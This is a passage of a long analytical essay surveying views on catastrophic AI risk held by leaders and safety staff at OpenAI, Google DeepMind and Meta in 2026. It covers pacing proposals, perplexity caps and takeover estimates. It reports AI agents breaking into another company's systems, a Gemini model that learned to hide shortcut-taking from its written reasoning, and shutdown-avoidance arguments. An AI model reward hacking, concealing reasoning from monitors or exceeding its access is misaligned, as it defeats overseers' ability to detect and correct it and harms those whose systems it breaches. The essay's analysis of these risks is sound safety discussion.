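- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
- Models have become much smarter even when they write out no reasoning at all.

He thought the problems might be solvable and described work on them. He also said GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released three days earlier, was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But the trend he described is worrying, because OpenAI's tool for finding misbehaviour is weakening as its models get better at causing harm.

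The best argument he could find for racing ahead was that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents, some of which will pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. He accepted this argument but refused to let it become "an excuse for recklessness". He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

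Pachocki's diagnosis and predicament are similar to Hubinger's, though he gave no probability of catastrophe to compare with Hubinger's. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the next paragraph, he wrote that this may not be what the field should collectively do. His reasoning is almost exactly what Coxon attributed to Anthropic, even though Coxon had said that OpenAI's staff did not take the stakes to heart as Anthropic's did.

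On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also published figures on how much AI was speeding up its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* contrasts the essay with OpenAI's figure that for every day its researchers worked, their AI agents did the equivalent of 3.1 more days of work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, drew the same contrast. Pachocki was asking for a collective slowdown, and others would need figures like these to judge whether he was right to ask, so publishing both was not necessarily hypocritical.

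### Christiano joins the board

Three days after Pachocki's essay, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. The committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian report *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

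*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Axios quotes him as saying that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of superintelligence, which he expects to happen without more robust alignment. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk considerably if it met the challenge. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and urged people to judge every developer by what outsiders can verify.

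Christiano's argument has two parts, and the first is about speed. Once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement yields more and better automated researchers, who produce the next improvement. Christiano noted that OpenAI expected it might have such systems within 18 months, or by about March 2028. In June, Altman and Pachocki had named the same month for AI doing only "a significant fraction" of the research. Christiano's own forecast was wider, from several months to several years.

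The other part is about motive. Developers train agents to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers have long thought this could, in principle, teach an agent to undermine human control, gather resources and cover its tracks, since these can all help it earn more. Christiano thought the summer's incidents suggested that the danger was no longer just theoretical. Amodei had argued in January that real models are too messy for the classic story of power-seeking to apply. Christiano's version requires only a training process that keeps rewarding success however the agent achieves it, even if the agent isn't single-minded.

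By November he was even more pessimistic. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that Christiano told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He also said that recent months looked roughly like what he would expect shortly before something really bad happened. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported Christiano's estimate and his opinion that AI companies should stop their work on better algorithms "right now".

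A 10% chance within one year is much more alarming than Christiano's 2023 takeover estimate, which had no such deadline. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, but it is for extinction, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Christiano is an overseer, not an employee, and he already held views like these when OpenAI chose him, so his appointment isn't evidence that OpenAI's own people have become more worried. It does show that the company was willing to give a vote on its releases to someone who thinks it is on the wrong track.

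### A limit on superintelligence, and how to measure it

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they gave human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to restrain it. Constantin (2026) describes the proposal's two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company has to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold.

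Altman and Brockman, whose company was founded to build superintelligence, wrote that they would give up on it altogether before letting it take control of the future from humans. But their proposal lacks detail. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Given what Pachocki had reported about monitoring in September, that limit might not be far off.

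The yardstick they favour is perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A model in pretraining learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Perplexity measures how badly it does on text it has not seen. For a test text of N tokens, its logarithm is:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. If the probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Researchers call the logarithm the model's loss, and a lower loss is better.

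Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this simple process and that other techniques mainly harness it. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Companies could agree not to go below a given score until their ability to understand and monitor their models reaches a certain milestone. He acknowledges that the figures will help OpenAI's competitors, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs that.

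Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the figures, as did Ajeya Cotra of METR. But Mowshowitz noticed a weakness in OpenAI's graph, which shows similar scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 even though they were released almost three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training. If the companies had capped perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, they could still have built most of the reasoning models of the next two years without exceeding it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape might come partly from the way OpenAI took the measurements.

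Jared Kaplan answered for Anthropic on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three problems with using it as a limit. It misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. A company can shift the number by changing how it trains or tests the model. And a cap would push companies to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to make progress. His data on four OpenAI models illustrate the first problem:

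| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index (higher means more capable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four models but only the third most capable, because o1 and o3 had far more reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss, while their index rose from 130 to 140.

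In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap, using models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capabilities still improved 52% as fast as the best open models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure about, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, since companies would move their researchers to whatever the cap didn't cover.

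Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements, so he and Kaplan are closer than they sound in the exchange. Kaplan wants to track a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, and he offered to share data with OpenAI. Both want to prevent recursive self-improvement from going beyond human oversight, but they disagree about how to limit their companies' models.

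### The range of opinion among staff

OpenAI staff who signed the July statement left comments, preserved in a copy by akrolsmir, that range from dread to reluctant support. Leo Gao, a member of technical staff, wrote of a "deadly race" toward an intelligence explosion and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao thought people would have to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, whose job is to prepare for misaligned models, worried that new models every few weeks would make misuse and misalignment more serious while the margin for error shrank. Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

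Some OpenAI employees outside the safety teams were also worried. David Clyde, who works on pretraining as Coxon did at Anthropic, was "quite afraid" of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written separately about AI agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond anyone's control.

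Joshua Achiam, who has long worked on safety at OpenAI, was more guarded. He didn't know what form the tools for pacing should take, or whether the government should focus on automated AI research, and he hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". But he thought the civilian and military uses of frontier AI might already justify pacing. Some employees seem to share Altman's fear of concentrated power. Brandon Houghton feared that rules covering only public models would drive the most advanced systems into private hands, where few people could use or inspect them. Joseph Krisciunas signed even though he firmly opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves.

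Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, signed without a comment. The views in his January 2025 essay, *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, differ considerably from those of both Gao and Pachocki. He did not expect the alignment problem to solve itself or an automated AI scientist to solve it for us, which puts him at odds with a central part of OpenAI's plan. He also argued that alignment should aim at robust, reasonable compliance rather than love for humanity, which Pachocki lists among the marks of an aligned AI. But Barak thought humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence if other powerful systems held it in check. He wrote this before the events of 2026 and may have changed his mind since.

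### Did evidence or business change Altman's mind?

One explanation for Altman's shifts is that he responds to what AI systems do. He relaxed when fears about early models did not come true, then became worried again after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. This explanation fits the timing in 2026 well, and Pachocki, who sees the same internal results, also became more worried and gave detailed technical reasons. It fits less well with 2015, when Altman was most alarmed and had almost no evidence.

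The commercial explanation fits the earlier years better than 2026. A warning about superhuman AI suited a nonprofit that wanted to recruit idealistic researchers, and a calmer tone suited a company seeking customers and tens of billions of dollars in investment. The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki map OpenAI’s “third phase” and IPO-day priorities* notes that the June 2026 plan came out on the day OpenAI announced its confidential filing to go public. If investors make chief executives sound more optimistic, Altman should have become more reassuring after that date, but he became less so.

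Altman's decision to speak out may have had a business motive, but that explanation is hard to test because it would have fitted his silence just as well. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue, and a limit that binds every company helps one that is behind. New rules also looked likely after the July breach, and it is better to help write them than to have them imposed. Fortune (2026) had already reported in April on critics who contrasted OpenAI's policy ideas with its executives' support for a political group friendly to the AI industry, to which Brockman was the largest donor.

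OpenAI paused some of its training and published figures that help its rivals, and a company acting purely for show would have looked for a smaller sacrifice. So the incidents of 2026 probably did change Altman's mind about how urgent the problem is. Business considerations may better explain the form of his proposals, under which OpenAI would give up very little until its competitors agree to do the same. If this is right, Altman might change his mind again after a year without a serious incident, and conclude that the fears of 2026 were misplaced too.

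## What do Google DeepMind's leaders and safety researchers believe?

Demis Hassabis has changed his public position much less than Altman has. For years he has said that AI could end in catastrophe, declined to say how likely that is, and wished for somewhat slower progress if everyone slowed down together. But he no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, and the executives who oversee the lab rarely talk about AI this way. It is harder to tell what the lab's safety researchers believe, because in 2025 they published a long plan for making alignment work, but some of their colleagues sound as worried as anyone at Anthropic.

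### Hassabis on risk and speed

In October 2023 Hassabis said the world had to take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change and respond without the same delay. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development that year, quotes the remark in a comparison of what AI companies say about extreme risks. It also cites a 2025 interview in which he called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". If a system can deceive its testers, the results of every other safety test are unreliable.

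In July 2025, Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he would not give a p(doom) because a number would imply a precision that nobody has. He said only that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". Those phrases could describe a risk of 2% or of 30%, so it is difficult to tell whether he has become more worried since.

Hassabis has been clearer about the pace of AI development. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most of the mental work people can, about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Amodei, speaking with him, expected it sooner. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace than even his own forecast would be good, because society needed time to get this right. Amodei replied that he would also prefer Hassabis's timeline, but that rival countries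 were building the same technology about as fast, and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He thought that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the race would be mainly between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work something out. In another interview that week, Hassabis said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too.

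In January, Hassabis was more willing than Amodei to slow down, and Amodei moved toward his position over the following months. But Hassabis would slow down only if everyone else did, so he may never have to.

Hassabis sounded more urgent as the year went on. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reported his appeal to use the "precious window before AGI arrives", and Axios described his proposal for an industry-funded standards body to review frontier models before release. Musk and Altman endorsed Amodei's plan for pacing within hours of its publication on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Hassabis followed that evening, writing that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment".

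A month later in Dublin, he called the year's hacks by AI agents "early warning shots". He thought current systems weren't powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security didn't catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he also asked for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities. On December 1, he publicly backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI risk and called regulation and governance "very important", according to Sina's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

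### Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

In 2011, when DeepMind was a year old, an interviewer for LessWrong asked Shane Legg, a cofounder and now its chief AGI scientist, how likely it was that badly made AI would lead to human extinction. Legg answered that it depended on the period, and for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He doubted that anybody had a good estimate. He also called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

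Legg's figure is conditional on human-level AI, and in the same interview he gave a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2028. If the danger doesn't depend on when it arrives, multiplying the two gives a 2.5% to 25% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2028 and extinction follows within a year. That range is wide enough to include estimates from both people who call themselves optimists and people who want to stop AI development.

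He still held the 2028 forecast in 2023, when he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how he thought alignment might work. He didn't expect anyone to contain a very capable system for long, so he thought developers would have to make it ethical from the start. The system would need a good model of the world, a good understanding of human ethics, and the ability to reason carefully about what to do. People could then check its reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute, he told Axios in 2025 that AI "can and should be regulated".

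Legg and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, so Legg evidently still took the danger seriously. But his later remarks are mostly about methods and rules, and he doesn't appear to have updated the 2011 estimate. He may have become more hopeful as he came to see a way of solving the problem. He may also speak more carefully as an executive of a Google company than he did at a small startup.

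### Pichai and the parent company

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but that Google's leaders do not and the company's official communications rarely mention them.

Pichai takes the risk more seriously than the Paris remark suggests. When Fridman asked him about p(doom) that June, he said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he trusted humanity to rise to meet the danger. Hassabis's comparison with climate change is a good reason to doubt that humanity will, since governments knew about climate change for decades and still responded slowly.

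Google and DeepMind can take different public positions partly because DeepMind doesn't control Google. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, in part because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. By contrast, Anthropic wrote its safety mission into its ownership structure, and a nonprofit still formally controls OpenAI.

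The separation became clearer in August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis had become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and Gemini's development, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. But Hassabis, the company's most prominent voice on catastrophic risk, now has less direct say over what it trains and when.

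Pichai also has to answer to investors, who were concerned that summer about whether Google was falling behind in AI. In July, *Google is not losing the AI race* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he rejected that claim but conceded that Google needed to improve at coding. Alphabet's quarterly revenue had reached $119.8 billion, and its cloud business had grown 82%. But by August its next flagship model was months late and several leading researchers had left, and its shares fell about 5% on news of the reorganization. In that position, he has little to gain from talking about extinction. Jeff Dean, who left his post as Google's chief scientist at the same time, said that working outside a public company let his new venture make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

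Hassabis can sincerely believe what he says about the danger while Pichai sincerely believes that Google must not fall behind. But Hassabis would need Pichai's agreement to act on his support for pacing, so that support is weaker evidence of what Google will do than Amodei's is of what Anthropic will do.

### The 2025 plan for alignment

The laboratory's safety researchers set out their views most fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Rohin Shah, Alex Irpan and colleagues published in April 2025. Its thirty authors include Legg, Neel Nanda, Anca Dragan and Victoria Krakovna. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a critical commentary, praised them for writing the plan down at all and called the 145-page paper a "monster".

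Google DeepMind's 2025 paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" addresses harm severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole, including extinction. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment covers only cases where the system knowingly does harm that its developers didn't intend. Harm that the system doesn't realize it is doing counts as a mistake. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

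The plan covers only misuse and misalignment in detail. DeepMind's researchers thought ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, would greatly reduce the risk from mistakes. They thought structural risks would need new institutions and norms, which a technical plan can't supply. The plan largely doesn't address Altman's fear of a few companies controlling AI.

The researchers proposed two lines of defence against misalignment: trying to build an aligned model, and limiting the damage if that fails. Building an aligned model is difficult mainly because people can't judge work they don't understand. The researchers therefore propose "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people check other AI systems, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. For the second line of defence, developers would borrow from computer security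 and treat the model like an employee who might be a spy. They would restrict its access, monitor its actions and send suspicious ones to a person for review.

All this assumes that today's methods will remain the route to powerful AI, that there is no reason for progress to stop at human level, and that very capable systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. The paper also assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI won't make large, sudden jumps in general capability while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

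The gradual progress described in the paper is relative to inputs such as research effort, so it could still happen quickly. If AI systems begin to do the research, that effort could grow very fast, and the paper acknowledged that people might then have little time to notice problems and react. It proposed having AI do more of the safety work too. OpenAI has the same plan, with the same weakness, because a laboratory would be relying on AI most when it had the least time to check whether that AI was aligned.

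The assumption matters because it lets researchers learn by trial and error, which a "treacherous turn" would prevent. The paper doesn't rule out such a turn, and its second line of defence is meant to work even against a model that is hiding its intentions. But that defence works only while the monitors are good enough to catch the model.

The paper seems to treat alignment as a hard engineering problem that people can probably make progress on with methods they can already describe. It doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and it presents much of the plan as a research agenda. This view is close to the intermediate scenarios that Anthropic described in 2023. The paper also concentrates on systems about as capable as the most skilled people. Hubinger's pessimism is mainly about aligning superintelligence, so he could accept most of the plan and still give a 10% chance of extinction.

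### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether the plan leaves people enough time depends on how much AI is accelerating research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on a new model, found no significant speed-up in the company's own AI progress. Google's internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organizational investment.

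The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that the share of code changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

Both findings can be true because writing code is only part of research. If coding takes up a fraction f of the work and AI makes it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

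speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is 30% of the work and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole process becomes only about 1.37 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that to only 1.43, because researchers would still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run on scarce chips. The speedup would be larger if AI took over those tasks too.

Less than seven weeks later, Kavukcuoglu said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, citing the Financial Times). He seems to have used the term loosely to mean AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. He said Google would keep human oversight.

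The remark is in tension with the October report but doesn't directly contradict it. AI's help may have grown in the meantime. Progress may also get harder as models improve, in which case Google needed the extra help just to keep its index rising at the old rate. Kavukcuoglu also had a commercial reason to present the laboratory as fast-moving after a year of delays. The October report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, though they describe the past and can't rule out a later acceleration.

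Amodei called for pacing in September partly because he believed progress had sharply accelerated. A researcher who thinks progress has been steady has a reason to worry less about the next two years, even if they agree with Amodei about everything else.

### The safety staff in their own words

Shah had a reputation for optimism before he joined DeepMind. In 2019 he told the research group AI Impacts that there was about a 90% chance that AI would turn out safe even without extra work by people especially concerned about the long-term future. That leaves up to a 10% chance of catastrophe without such work, which is close to Hubinger's figure for the next decade alone. In August 2024, Shah, Dragan and their colleague Sebastian Farquhar described their group as DeepMind's main team working on "technical approaches to existential risk from AI systems".

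Nanda leads work on interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying the computations inside it. Like Hubinger, he has acknowledged the limits of his own field. In his May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he said interpretability could provide one useful layer of protection among several, but he didn't expect it, or any other known method, to show with high confidence that a very capable model was safe.

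Gradual progress lets companies learn by trial and error, but that makes alignment easier only if they act on the errors. In a May 2020 essay, Krakovna, who helped found the Future of Life Institute and later co-wrote the 2025 plan, compared a slow arrival of powerful AI to the coronavirus pandemic. Governments had past epidemics to learn from and weeks of warning, and most of them wasted both. She wrote that unless institutions improved, people shouldn't expect even a slow transition to have "a good default outcome".

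Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google, mostly writes about particular tests and safeguards. In April 2025 she, Shah, Legg and the security executive Four Flynn wrote that AGI "could be here within the coming years". *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accident in one training run, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It had learned to leave the penalized thoughts out of its reasoning. This supports Pachocki's concern about monitoring and is a problem for Legg's idea that people can check a system's ethics by reading its reasoning.

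All four signed the July 2026 statement on pacing, though a far smaller share of Google's workforce signed than of Anthropic's. akrolsmir's copy shows no comments from the four, but it includes some from other Google employees. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AGI safety, wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Until they could, Dotiwalla wanted the option of a coordinated slowdown. Swante Scholz worried about Google's part in the race, which Scholz thought made "catastrophic or existential risks from AI much more likely".

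Some of their colleagues were less sure about the remedy. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist in frontier AI, feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least follow proper research. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer, wrote that competition made all the labs minimize their work on catastrophic risks, even though most industry leaders see an uncomfortably high chance of things going terribly wrong.

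Google DeepMind's safety researchers are probably a little more optimistic than Anthropic's about whether known methods can work. In 2022 Krakovna published the alignment team's responses to a famously pessimistic list of reasons why AI would kill everyone. The team accepted many of the list's points about the danger, but mostly rejected the claim that developers couldn't cooperate to avoid it. The 2025 plan is similar in tone. But the evidence is limited, because most of it predates the events of 2026, when several people at Anthropic and OpenAI became more outspoken.

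The clearer difference is that they say less in public about how worried they are. None of the four has a widely cited recent estimate like Hubinger's, and they mostly write about methods, which worried and hopeful researchers may discuss in much the same way. Employees of a large corporation with many other businesses may also feel less free to speculate in public about extinction than people whose employer was founded to prevent it. Dotiwalla and Scholz, who did say how they felt, sound much like the worried staff at Anthropic.

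## What do Meta's leaders and safety researchers believe?

Meta is known as the company that doesn't take AI catastrophe seriously, and much of that reputation comes from Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025. In 2024 LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called the idea of AI as an existential threat "complete B.S.", and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a "moral panic". According to the Future of Life Institute, LeCun and Mark Zuckerberg argued against such fears more strongly than anyone else at a major AI company. LeCun and Clegg have since left, and Zuckerberg's position has changed.

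### LeCun's argument

LeCun thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence when nobody had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a machine cleverer than a house cat. He was relaxed because he thought that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and that when some other kind of AI got there, engineers could build it so that people stayed in control.

Language models learn by predicting text, and LeCun thinks text leaves out most of what even an animal knows about the physical world. He has also argued that long answers are bound to go wrong. A model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of sending the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is:

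P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

The main reply is that models do recover from mistakes. Reasoning models notice them and go back, and by 2026 they were producing long proofs of the kind that impressed Jack Clark. LeCun's specific predictions have also fared badly. In January 2022 he said that no model trained only on text, however large, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

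Many other researchers shared his doubts, though. The technology blogger Jeremy Daly cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the advances of 2026, some of which came from changes in training and not from scale alone.

LeCun's case for control rests on a design he published in 2022, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system would predict the consequences of each plan it could follow, score them, and choose the plan with the lowest total:

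total cost = task cost + guardrail cost

The task cost is high when a plan fails to do what the user asked, and the guardrail cost is high when the plan would hurt someone or break a rule. Developers would set the guardrails in advance and the system couldn't change them, so LeCun thinks it would have to respect them. He also thinks the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and has little to do with intelligence, so machines won't have it unless someone builds it in.

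Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the point about domination in a public exchange with LeCun in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee while off. LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. But then the system's safety depends on how well people write the safeguards. Designers have to turn "don't hurt anyone" into a calculation, and a very capable planner will search enormous numbers of plans, including any that score well for reasons the designers missed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a related argument, objecting that the 2022 design left the hard part of alignment unsolved.

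LeCun would fix bad guardrails by trial and error, as engineers do with aircraft. That works if the early failures are survivable, which his critics doubt.

LeCun's guardrails are also meant for a kind of AI that the frontier companies aren't selling. If he is wrong and language models do lead to superintelligence, his argument that AI can be controlled doesn't apply to them. He has himself complained that nobody can build firm rules into a language model.

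### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Zuckerberg was once as dismissive of AI's dangers as LeCun. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* recounts that in 2014 he told Elon Musk that talk of these dangers didn't make much sense because neural networks were so far from superintelligence. Ten years later he agreed that bioweapons were a sensible worry, but he still classed deception by AI systems among "longer-term theoretical risks". In a 2025 memo he acknowledged that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns". Transformer doubted that he understood what he was promising, because he talked about smart glasses while other executives talked about curing cancer. Max Kesin, a Meta employee, replied that Zuckerberg was more thoughtful inside the company.

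On July 28, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg published an op-ed in the Wall Street Journal. *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes his view that the defining question about superintelligence is "who will have access to it". He also predicted that widely shared superintelligence would create jobs (Revell, *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*, 2026). Two weeks later he expanded the op-ed into a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

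In the essay, Zuckerberg acknowledges the risk of losing control of AI, writing that it might gain enough power to put humanity "in peril". His theory is that giving everyone powerful AI would prevent this. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. In his view, the same holds for hacking, business, and AI itself. He expects that billions of agents, each serving a different person, would keep one another in check, and so would models from rival companies. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a company to train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

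Sam Altman has a similar fear of concentrated power, but he came to support pacing. Zuckerberg concluded instead that delaying American models by even a month could be a serious risk.

The analogy with lawyers is weaker than it looks, because a court gives each side a turn and has a judge. Someone who releases an engineered virus doesn't have to wait for the defence to reply, and a defender with equally good AI still needs time to make and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg noted that such attacks have been possible for decades but rare, and said that society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg never explains how this approach would handle a harm that people can't learn from and correct, such as an engineered pandemic.

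Zuckerberg raised another difficulty himself. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power, and so outmatch everyone else combined. His answer is for companies to build so much capacity that the "significant majority" can serve people's own goals. Suppose the self-improving system has a fraction f of the world's computing power and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else. Its share of the world's effective AI power is then:

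share = fk / (fk + 1 − f)

With a tenth of the computing power and Zuckerberg's factor of 100, the self-improving system would have 92% of the effective total. With a hundredth, it would have half. So reserving most of the hardware for people doesn't preserve the balance unless their agents get the same improvements, and people would have to rely on the self-improving system to share them. Zuckerberg also said that if such a system showed signs of harmful behaviour, the companies "should coordinate and adjust appropriately", but five weeks later he argued that they had no need to coordinate.

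### The argument from customers and liability

On September 15, three days after Dario Amodei called for pacing, Zuckerberg (2026) posted a reply on X that named nobody. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, placed him closer to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who thinks companies should fix unsafe products but otherwise "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg's argument goes roughly like this:

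1. People won't use agents that are misaligned with them, so a company that neglects alignment will lose customers.
2. A company whose models cause harm faces "significant liability".
3. Every company therefore has a strong incentive to train its models safely, even if that takes longer.
4. Each company can slow down, bring in outside evaluators or limit the computing power it spends on self-improvement without waiting for the others.
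5. So the industry doesn't need a coordinated slowdown.

Zuckerberg's example was Muse, the personal AI agent that Meta launched in September. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Meta had delayed it for several months to make it safer. Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had done this without first asking its rivals to do the same. In a later interview with NBC, quoted in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he said there was "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right".

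He is right about many faults. An agent that reads your messages and spends your money has to be trustworthy, and it would not sell if it leaked those messages. But Muse is an easy case, because the people it was most likely to harm were also the people deciding whether to use it.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

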